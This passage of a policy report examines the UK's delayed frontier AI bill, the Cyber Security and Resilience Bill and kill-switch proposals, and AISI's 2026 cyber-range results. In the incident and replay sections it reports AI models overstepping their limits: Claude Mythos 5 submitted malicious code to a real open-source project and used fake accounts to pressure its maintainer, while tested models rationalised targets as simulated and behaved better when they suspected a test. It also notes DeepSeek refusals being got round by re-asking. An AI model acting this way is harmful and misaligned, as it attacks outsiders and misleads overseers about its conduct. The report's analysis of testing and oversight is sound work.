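Kyle gave the fullest account of the planned bill on 3 December 2024, in evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2024). He argued that nobody could justify leaving such powerful technology to a voluntary code among the companies, but stressed that he was not changing the code, "merely putting it on to a statutory footing". He said he would also make the institute an arm's-length body, so that no minister, "including me", could interfere with it.

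Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer who campaigns for AI legislation, later wrote in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* that a draft bill was supposed to be ready at the end of 2024, but none appeared.

### What the short bill would have done

It is unclear whether a complete draft of the bill ever existed. In February 2025 Lord Vallance, the science minister, told MPs that "there is no Bill at the moment", only a series of discussions about what it might look like (the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025)). Ministers' remarks and press reports are the only sources for what the bill might have contained.

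| Proposal | How it is known |
|---|---|
| Make companies' voluntary commitments legally binding | Ministers said so publicly |
| Make the institute an arm's-length body with objectives set in law | Kyle said so publicly |
| Require frontier developers to release their safety data | Kyle said so publicly in 2024 |
| Require developers to give the institute their models for testing | Press reports of February 2025 that relied on unnamed Labour sources |
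| Impose duties once a model reaches a set level of hacking ability | No minister or press report mentioned this |

The duty to hand over models would have been the biggest change. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* and Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* both described it as the main purpose of the bill. Both articles followed a report in The Guardian, so neither independently confirms the other. Kyle's remarks in November about giving the testing agreements legal force make the duty plausible, but he did not state it explicitly.

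In one official document, however, the government told MPs in January 2025 that a statutory footing would strengthen the institute's *voluntary* collaboration with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). This is an odd way to describe the institute's work if developers would soon be legally required to give it their models. Ministers may have wanted compulsory testing alongside voluntary research, or they may not have decided.

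It is also unclear which "voluntary code" Kyle meant. In a written answer in January 2025, published by Parallel Parliament, the minister Feryal Clark said the proposals would build on the commitments made at both Bletchley and Seoul. Laws based on each would be very different, because the Bletchley agreement was about government testing and the Seoul commitments were about thresholds that companies set for themselves.

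A law that simply enforced the Seoul commitments would have given companies a reason to keep their thresholds vague. OpenAI, which had written a fairly specific cyber threshold, could have broken the law by releasing a model that crossed it, while Cohere, which had no cyber threshold, could have released a similar model without breaching one. Parliament could have avoided this by setting a common minimum, but Kyle had promised the industry that he would not change the existing level of regulation.

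No version of the bill that ministers or the press described made cyber capability a condition for coverage. The law would have applied to the "most powerful" models, and in January 2025 the government still planned to consult on how to identify them, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Kyle's plan in opposition referred to a level of capability, but not specifically to hacking.

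Compulsory testing would probably have revealed dangerous hacking ability. But nobody reported what would happen next, such as whether the institute could delay a release or require better safeguards, who would enforce the duty, or what the penalty would be. The short bill therefore looks more like a right of access to models than a legal requirement to act when testing finds such ability.

That right would still have been valuable, because it might have stopped Anthropic from withholding its latest model from the institute in September 2026. This would have depended largely on whether the law applied to companies based abroad, which the Conservatives had also left open.

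### How the promise faded

The first reported postponement came in February 2025, the month Kyle renamed the institute. City AM reported that, according to three unnamed Labour sources, the bill would wait until at least the summer. Ministers were reluctant to discourage investment by American technology firms and wanted to align with the Trump administration. The law firm Lewis Silkin wrote in *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025) that the bill would arrive in summer 2025 "(if at all)".

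In April Vallance told MPs that the law would focus on artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, according to Hersey (2025), *UK's AI law to focus on levels of intelligence yet to exist*. Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that matches people at most kinds of work, and superintelligence means AI that far surpasses them. A law limited to such systems would have been a poor defence against hacking, because a model can be a very good hacker without matching people at most other kinds of work. It would probably not have covered the version of Claude that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used that September.

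In June, Tech Monitor, again following The Guardian, reported that Kyle now intended to introduce a broader bill in the next parliamentary session. Although he had earlier ruled out a Christmas tree bill, this one would cover copyright, one of the most contentious subjects in technology policy, as well as safety. Unnamed sources said the session might not open until May 2026.

The consultation, due "shortly" after July 2024, had still not appeared, though the law firm Burges Salmon had expected it in spring 2025. In a Lords exchange in July 2025, Vallance said the government was still preparing it and that it would be "very wrong to try to rush this" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones quoted Kyle's Munich warning about state-sponsored hackers and asked why ministers were not acting more urgently. Vallance agreed the matter was urgent and pointed to other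 legislation, including the Online Safety Act.

Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September. By 17 November a minister would no longer confirm "the timing of any such Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). In December an MP asked in the Commons whether the bill would require evaluations of frontier models before release (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Holmes wrote in spring 2026 that ministers had promised the consultation again for late autumn and again failed to publish it.

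The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 included plans on cyber security, health data, digital identity and facial recognition, but no AI bill. When peers asked about AI regulation three weeks later, Baroness Lloyd pointed to a planned Regulating for Growth Bill. It would let businesses test new technologies in "sandboxes", controlled trials in which regulators can relax some rules. A company might use one to test a self-driving ship, but the bill would not help the institute obtain a frontier model.

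### Testing the reasons for delay

**Investment.** The fear that regulation would drive away investors comes mainly from unnamed sources, and it contradicts Kyle's argument that the bill would reassure them. Labour's promise of a bill had not obviously deterred investors. Kyle told MPs that at an investment summit in October 2024, three months after the King's Speech, companies had committed £24.3 billion to projects directly related to AI. This is modest evidence, since a firm can build data centres in Britain without developing a frontier model. But a duty to hand over models would also have been a small burden, since several companies were already sharing theirs.

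In February 2025 the Conservative peer Viscount Camrose complained that uncertainty about the delayed bill was "creating real challenges for AI labs and their customers", according to Parallel Parliament.

**Relations with the United States** are a more convincing reason for the delay. Most of the companies the bill would have covered were American, the Trump administration was hostile to foreign regulation of them, and Britain wanted to avoid tariffs. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* linked the delay to these trade concerns. Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons committee, also worried that ministers were trying to please Washington, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*.

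Ministers did not confirm it. When an MP asked Vallance whether Trump's repeal of President Biden's order on AI had affected the drafting, he replied that there was no bill to affect. But he said it was "pretty pointless" for one country to have completely bespoke rules, and that Britain was looking for ways to harmonise with both the US and the EU. This is a reasonable argument against an unusual British safety standard, but a weaker one against a duty to submit models to an institute that already worked closely with its American counterpart.

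American pressure also explains the later delays better than the first. Trump won the election in November 2024, but Kyle was still defending the bill to MPs a month later, and the draft missed its end-of-year date before Trump took office.

By June 2026 American policy had also changed. Trump had just issued an order on government review of new frontier models before release, and peers disagreed about what it required in a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026). Baroness Alexander of Cleveden said it compelled companies to submit models, while Lord Taylor of Warwick urged Britain to go further than the Americans by making review mandatory. Either way, it had become harder to argue that testing models before release would put Britain at odds with the United States.

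AI companies and the creative industries disagreed over whether developers could train models on books, articles and images without permission. Vallance told MPs in February 2025 that reproducing a work was clearly a breach of copyright, and that the dispute was about models that learn from vast amounts of material collected from the web. The government needed to settle the dispute, and a single bill would have taken less of Parliament's time than two.

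Ministers combined model testing with a dispute between publishers and technology firms, so testing had to wait for the two sides to agree, even though their dispute had nothing to do with whether a model could break into a hospital's network. In June 2026 peers were still complaining that ministers had not even required the firms to identify the programs that collect publishers' material.

When Lord Harper, a Conservative, asked after the King's Speech why the government had changed its approach, Lloyd repeated its case for leaving AI to existing regulators at the point of use.

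Labour already held this view when it was promising a bill, so the view does not explain the change. Vallance told MPs in February 2025 that "most AI should be regulated at the point of use", and gave that as the reason for limiting the new law to frontier models. Lloyd kept the general rule but did not say why the government had dropped the exception for frontier models. Holmes asked her what would happen in an area with no competent regulator, but she answered only his other question, saying that consistency was not always the most important principle.

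Vallance's warning against rushing was partly justified, since the institute's tests were still changing quickly in 2025. It does not explain why the government published no consultation in 22 months, when a consultation would have been a way to get the law right. The Conservatives had made legislation depend partly on whether all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively. By the end of 2025, that condition for legislating looked close to being met, because eight of the twenty signatories of the Seoul commitments had not published a safety framework.

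### Lord Holmes's bill and the wider argument

Holmes had introduced his own AI regulation bill in November 2023. It was a private member's bill, which is proposed by a member who is not a minister and rarely becomes law without government support. The Lords passed it in May 2024, but it lapsed before the general election. He introduced it again in March 2025.

Holmes's bill would have created an independent AI regulator, giving British frontier AI policy the enforcer it lacked. Holmes also wanted common principles in law, a responsible officer for AI in businesses, and labelling to help protect intellectual property. The bill was much broader than Kyle's plan and would have affected recruitment firms as well as OpenAI. None of its duties depended on an AI system's hacking ability.

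Holmes's short paper *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (February 2026) rejected the government's "wait and see" approach. Holmes added in *Computer Weekly* that ministers had indicated that frontier AI, copyright and chatbots needed primary legislation (an Act of Parliament), yet had introduced neither a general bill nor separate ones. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, warned at the paper's launch that "wait and see" leads to tackling problems one by one as they appear.

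Critics often cited an Ada Lovelace Institute finding that 89% of the public supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. That shows broad support for regulation but gives little evidence of how a frontier bill should be designed, a question few people would have studied.

Some critics wanted the narrower law that Labour had promised. PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* called for the institute to have the regulatory powers to deal with the most advanced systems. The Labour peer Lord Watson of Invergowrie told the June debate that the risk from Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability, arose when the company developed it. Anthropic had chosen not to release it publicly, but a more profit-driven company might decide differently.

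Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, drew the opposite conclusion from the same case. He thought Anthropic's decision to give Mythos to the institute showed that companies had a commercial incentive to put safety first, but Anthropic declined to submit its next model three months later. He also argued that more regulation would favour large firms that could afford compliance departments, which is a weak objection to a law limited to a handful of the largest developers.

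Lloyd had better evidence for the voluntary system. She said that Anthropic and OpenAI had both strengthened their safeguards because of the institute's findings, so testing without legal powers had achieved something. She gave no examples, and improvements by two cooperative companies do not show how an uncooperative one would respond.

Lord Rees of Ludlow, the astronomer, raised a difficulty for any British law. He said inspectors can police nuclear weapons because building one requires large, conspicuous facilities, but cyber criminals are much harder to find. A frontier bill would have covered the few, fairly conspicuous companies that train the largest models, but it would have done little about a criminal using an open-weight model from abroad.

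Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, was more worried about the institute's survival. It was only a unit within a government department, so ministers could repurpose or close it overnight. He had proposed a private member's bill to make it an independent statutory body that would test advanced models and advise the government and Parliament. As he described it to peers, the bill would have protected the institute without obliging any company to give it a model. The bill was not drawn in the ballot for debating time.

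## 2026: what the institute's tests of the newest models found

While ministers put off the frontier AI bill, the models it would have covered became much better at hacking. In late 2025 the best models rarely got past the first flag in one of the institute's cyber ranges. By November 2026 an OpenAI model could take over a better-protected network on every attempt. Between those dates, a model the institute was testing attacked real people on the internet.

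### From a weak network to a hardened one

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. UK AISI gave the model five attempts at each capture-the-flag task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt for the harder ones. The model succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The institute also used The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, averaged 16 and never finished. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens per run.

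Earlier results on the same range also depended heavily on run length. *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, a March summary of the institute's findings, reports that Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps in ordinary runs and 15.6 in extended ones. The best model 18 months earlier had completed fewer than two. The summary estimates that a person would need about 14 hours to complete the range, so the institute's later figure of 20 hours is probably approximate.

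The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, at least once it had access. The range did not test whether the model could get in from outside. Mythos Preview failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck on the ordinary computers, so the test provided little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

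Cooling Tower remained unsolved for about another month. On 13 May, the day the King's Speech left out the AI bill, the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The new version also completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of improvement than the result on The Last Ones, because with only ten attempts each, two equally good models that succeed a little under half the time would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

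OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached roughly the same level as Claude Mythos within weeks. It finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and scored 71.4% on expert tasks, according to Guavy's *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos in Cyberattack Capabilities*.

The institute had said in April that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that their results would not distinguish the best models from each other. It spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Zero Energy follows many practices that experts recommend to companies, and its builders did not plant a way in.

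AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. Their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every attempt. The median successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's median was 15.4 hours and $168, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

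| Range | Model | Runs in which the model completed the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, May version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, May version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
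| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

A model with a true success rate of 75% would succeed in all 12 attempts only about 3% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

The test was still easier than a real attack. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explained. The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a customer using the public version would probably get much less help. The results are better evidence of what someone could do after stealing the model or getting past its safeguards.

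The institute had published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, and said it expected to test other companies' models later.

### How quickly open-weight models catch up

All the models in the table are closed, which means their developers can restrict or withdraw access to them. In July 2026 the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how soon similar hacking ability becomes available in models that anyone can download.

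The institute gave two leading open-weight models 70 hacking tasks, ranging from non-expert to expert level, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It then counted the months between each model's release and the release of closed models with similar scores. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also Chinese, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The comparisons gave the same results when the institute used all 96 of its tasks and allowed 50 million tokens.

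The institute also ran both models on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which had come out just under seven months earlier. The institute therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

That estimate is too favourable to DeepSeek. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking. In long attacks, V4-Pro must therefore have been more than seven months behind the best closed models. The institute gave this comparison less weight because it had only a few cyber ranges and could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it struggled to follow a long plan.

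Outsiders cannot check how much the lag has narrowed, because the older figure comes from internal tests. The current lag could be a little shorter than the institute estimated, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models.

Open-weight models were also cheaper. A full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek sometimes refused a task, but staff got round this by asking again a few times.

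These findings are a problem for a policy that relies on access to a few companies. The institute can test a closed model before release and suggest better safeguards, and the company can limit who uses it. A developer that releases its model's weights can no longer limit who uses the model, and unless the developer shares it early, the institute can test it only after release. The institute planned to test another Chinese model, Kimi K3, "once its weights are publicly released", which is too late to influence the release.

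By the end of 2025, Zhipu AI had not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul, and Britain would find it hard to enforce a law against a developer in China.

Early access to closed models is still useful as a warning. The institute described the time open-weight models take to catch up as "preparation time" for defenders with access to the best closed systems. A lag of four to seven months would put an open-weight equivalent of the first Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. The institute cautioned that it could not predict from this estimate whether open-weight models would match that model's unusually large improvement.

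The test of Kimi K3 gave some support to this caution. The Decoder reported that the British institute and its American counterpart found the model better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

The lag study led the institute to repeat the NCSC's advice that organisations should get the basics of security right and use AI to defend themselves. The study did not lead to any new rule for developers.

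### The test that reached real people

In July 2026 the institute was comparing an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. In ten of those runs, agents took action against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

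In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the person who approved changes. A human maintainer spotted and rejected the code. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so the model did not break out of a sealed environment. Staff had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that detect and block hacking, to measure what a capable attacker could get a model to do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) noted that internet access had been standard in the institute's cyber tests but no longer was.

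The agents' instructions did not forbid them from using the internet against outsiders. In some runs, an error in the instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve within the agent's limits. The error explains only part of the behaviour, because the agent did the same in some runs where it had everything it needed.

The institute stressed that the models were not commercially available in the form it had tested. This is less reassuring for Mythos 5 than for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to invited organisations, but without the classifiers built into its public version, Fable 5.

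The behaviour began on 25 July. The institute discovered it on 28 July through a general security alert, because it had no system for watching the agents as they worked, and stopped the runs within an hour. It found no evidence of real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects. It acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had also had tests that spilled onto the internet. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the NCSC, told Scientific American that the common failure was that nobody was monitoring them. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that a setup error had connected models to the internet after the company told them they had no access.

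In response to the incident, the institute tightened its control of internet access, began building live monitoring and searched about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour. It also told GitHub, which hosted the software project, and contacted the people affected. In October, AISI (2026) said test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

### What the replays showed

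Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as "personas", so it might have believed that they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

An agent on a long task regularly summarises its record and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then let the model continue, with another program simulating the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the limits of the task.

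After the researchers added about four pieces of evidence that the target was real, Mythos 5's answers usually described the attack as harmful and out of bounds. Yet it continued attacking in every run, even with 16 pieces of evidence. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use these assistants too. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They called this "motivated reasoning" and thought that training models to complete tasks might encourage it, but they could not check without more details of Anthropic's training.

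The researchers also replayed the incident with six other models, and all but Claude Opus 5.5 also frequently continued the attack after saying it would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between words and actions in just three models, including Mythos 5.

To see whether the behaviour was limited to one incident, the institute gave eight models 100 different simulated hacking challenges. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

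| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The low scores are harder to interpret than the high ones. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because of perceived practical obstacles rather than ethical objections to the attack. Anthropic's newer models were much more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being tested, and models may behave better than usual when they suspect this. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of runs.

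According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagreed about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they knew they were being tested. The institute's researchers said they could not be confident that training was the cause. That seems right, because the models that behaved better also recognised the test more often.

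GPT-6 Astra's score has the opposite problem, because the model might have been more careful with real targets. It stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. Even so, it attacked someone its instructions had placed outside the task.

A statutory cyber trigger based on hacking skill would not measure the risk that a model attacks people without being told to. The replays tested for that risk, whereas Zero Energy tested whether a model could break into a network when asked. Opus 5.5 did well in the replays, but that does not mean it lacks the skill to attack. Parliament could write separate conditions for the two risks, though a condition on unprompted attacks would be difficult to enforce if models behaved better whenever they recognised a test.

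### Did a result change a release?

There is no public evidence that the institute's findings delayed, restricted or stopped the release of any of these models. The companies made important release decisions in 2026, but the known reasons for them did not come from the institute's findings.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. Shah reported that the company considered the model too powerful for general release. The institute's results supported the restriction but do not appear to have caused it, because Anthropic had announced the model before the institute published them. The institute may have influenced Anthropic privately, but neither has said so.

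GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented case of tests affecting a release, but OpenAI ran those tests itself. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out, based on preliminary tests, that the model had reached "Critical", a higher cyber threshold than the one its earlier models had met. A model reaches this threshold if it can either find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

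OpenAI then rated the model Critical and strengthened its safeguards before releasing it in September. OpenAI reported that, in tests designed to trick it into helping with prohibited hacking, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also applied stricter limits to customers it considered high risk.

The institute had also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published on 28 September, reported that the model attacked outsiders more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. OpenAI nevertheless described it at release as "better aligned than GPT‑5.6 Sol". Both statements could be true, since OpenAI used a wider set of tests and the model usually suspected that the institute's scenarios were fake. But OpenAI did not have to explain the difference to the institute or anyone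 else before releasing the model.

The institute is most likely to have made a difference to safeguards. According to its website, it had been working voluntarily with Anthropic and OpenAI since at least September 2025 to improve their models' security. Baroness Lloyd's claim that the institute's findings led both companies to strengthen their safeguards is therefore plausible, but without examples, outsiders cannot tell how much changed or whether the companies rejected any of its advice.

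The July incident had little visible effect on what the companies sold. Anthropic investigated and shared findings with the institute. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reports that the company also called for a wider discussion of how to test capable agents safely. Anthropic had already limited Mythos 5 to invited organisations.

The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released it within about a week. On 1 December the institute published its Zero Energy results, which supported the Critical rating OpenAI had already given the model. The NCSC responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, but OpenAI's customers had already been using the model for about two weeks.

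## The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and its clause on AI

When the NCSC told organisations in December 2026 to reassess their resilience, Parliament had almost finished work on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would legally require some of them to do so. The bill places duties on organisations that hackers might attack and on some of their suppliers. In October 2026, eleven months after introducing it, ministers added a clause on AI that could give them power over developers whose models essential services depend on, although the government had not written the bill to regulate AI developers. Whether the clause covers a developer depends on who uses its model, so a developer would not come under it just because its model was very good at hacking.

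### The Bill as introduced

The government introduced the Bill in the Commons on 12 November 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). The Bill updates the 2018 Regulations, which already put security duties on large providers of services such as energy and water. *Major changes to UK cyber legislation*, a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that some of the changes mirror European ones.

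The Bill's biggest change is to put duties on more organisations. Attackers often reach a well-known organisation through a little-known supplier. In June 2024 a ransomware attack on Synnovis, which analysed blood tests for London hospitals, disrupted more than 11,000 appointments and procedures. The 2018 Regulations put duties on large hospital trusts but not on a laboratory that served them.

Kennedys' *The bill reshaping the cyber security landscape (UK)* lists four kinds of organisation that the Bill would add. An AI developer could belong to some of them.

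| New group | Who is in it | When an AI developer might belong |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Sites with an IT load of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself | It runs a large data centre in Britain |
| Managed service providers | Medium and large firms that run other organisations' IT | It also manages its clients' systems |
| Large load controllers | Firms that remotely control at least 300 megawatts of electricity demand, for example from car chargers | Almost never |
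| Critical suppliers | Companies that a regulator designates because their failure could seriously disrupt a regulated service | An essential service relies heavily on its model |

In the first two groups, the duties concern the security of the data centre or the managed service, not the hacking ability of a developer's models.

The critical-supplier rules are the part of the Bill that matters for AI. As introduced, the Bill let a regulator designate a company as a critical supplier if it supplied goods or services directly to a regulated organisation and relied on computer systems to do so. The regulator also had to conclude that an incident affecting those systems could disrupt the service badly enough to have a significant impact on the economy or daily life. Regulators would assess each company individually. In a committee debate on 5 February 2026, Narayan said that size was not "a complete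 or perfect proxy" for risk and that regulators could use these provisions to bring in smaller providers (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate*, 2026).

Organisations would have to report incidents sooner. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) explains that they would have to send a first notification within 24 hours of learning of a qualifying incident, and a fuller report within 72 hours. The first notification would only have to identify the organisation, the service and the incident. Both the regulator and the NCSC would receive the notifications. Data centre operators, managed service providers and digital services such as cloud computing would also have to identify the customers the incident had probably harmed, and tell them.

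The Bill would require reports of some incidents that have not yet disrupted anything. Under the 2018 Regulations, an electricity company might not have to report a hacker who got into its control system and waited there, because the power stayed on. The Bill would require a report if the hacker had significantly compromised the system's security.

The maximum fines would rise too. As introduced, the Bill would let regulators fine an organisation up to £17 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, for more serious failures, and £10 million or 2% for lesser ones. A company with a turnover of £10 billion could face a fine of up to £400 million, compared with £17 million under the 2018 Regulations. The Bill would also give regulators more ways to share information and to recover their costs from the firms they supervise.

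The bill would let ministers make regulations that impose further security duties or cover more kinds of organisation, without another Act. It would also let them direct a regulated organisation to act when a threat to its systems put national security at risk. Baroness Lloyd was still proposing several changes to the summary of this second power in summer 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

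### AI as one threat among many

For most of its passage, the Bill treated AI as something that attackers might use. Managed service providers would have to take account of the "state of the art" in security, including the techniques attackers may use, and the government confirmed in a committee debate that this covered AI (Parallel Parliament, 2026). An IT firm might therefore have to prepare for phishing messages written by a model, but the model's developer would have no matching duty to prevent the model from writing them.

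PauseAI UK (2026), the British branch of the campaign group, told the committee in January that the criteria for reporting incidents would miss failures of AI systems and that the reporting arrangements left out the institute. For example, a water company might use an AI agent to decide which pipes to inspect. If the agent made bad decisions for months without a break-in or a sudden loss of service, the company might never have an "incident" to report, although the institute would probably want to know.

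MPs raised AI again when they discussed the reporting clause in February. According to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*, the Opposition's spokesperson recalled that the government had originally planned an AI bill and asked what it intended to do now. On incident reporting, Narayan answered that the Bill did not specify particular risk factors. This spares operators from having to establish whether AI caused a power cut before deciding to report it, but it also means a regulator could collect hundreds of reports and still not know how many involved AI.

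### The proposals for a "kill switch"

Some MPs wanted ministers to be able to turn AI systems off. *Alex Sobel's amendment*, a new clause proposed by the Labour MP, would have allowed regulations to give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems used there, in "an AI security or operational emergency". ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, backed the proposal. Computer Weekly reported that it was aimed at systems posing a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security.

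Sobel's definition of an AI system covered any machine-based system that can infer from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations, so it would have included a supermarket's sales forecasting software as well as GPT-6 Astra. The requirement for an emergency was almost the only limit on the power. Even in an emergency, the person required to comply would usually have been the operator of the data centre, who might have had no part in developing the model.

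The Bill went to the Lords without this power. The Commons last debated the whole Bill on 16 June. That day, MPs also voted by 255 to 77 against requiring the government to publish a strategy on dependence on foreign technology. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* gives the figures.

In early September, peers called for emergency powers in the form of a "kill switch" for powerful AI systems used in Britain, which they described as a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). The attraction is speed. In the institute's July incident, staff stopped the agents within an hour of discovering them, but those agents were running on the institute's systems. If agents in a commercial data centre were attacking hospitals and the operator refused to act, ministers would want a clear power to intervene.

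Such a power would have limited reach. Most frontier models run largely on computers in the United States, and those copies would keep running if a British minister closed a data centre in Slough. The closure could also cut off hospitals or banks that used the same building. Nobody can switch off every copy of an open-weight model. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported a different objection, that British firms would still depend on foreign technology. This is partly an objection to the switch itself, because turning off a model would do more harm if many essential services relied on a few American ones.

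### The announcement of 12 October

The government responded on 12 October in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026). Narayan told MPs that the state could not "rely solely on the companies developing these technologies" to assess and manage the risks. He said the government was considering how the Bill could deal better with AI cyber attacks and loss of control. His examples were reporting near misses, reducing the risks that AI creates across organisations, and investigating AI incidents so that others could learn from them.

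The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said only that the government would "explore" strengthening parts of the Bill, and that it would work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and affected operators.

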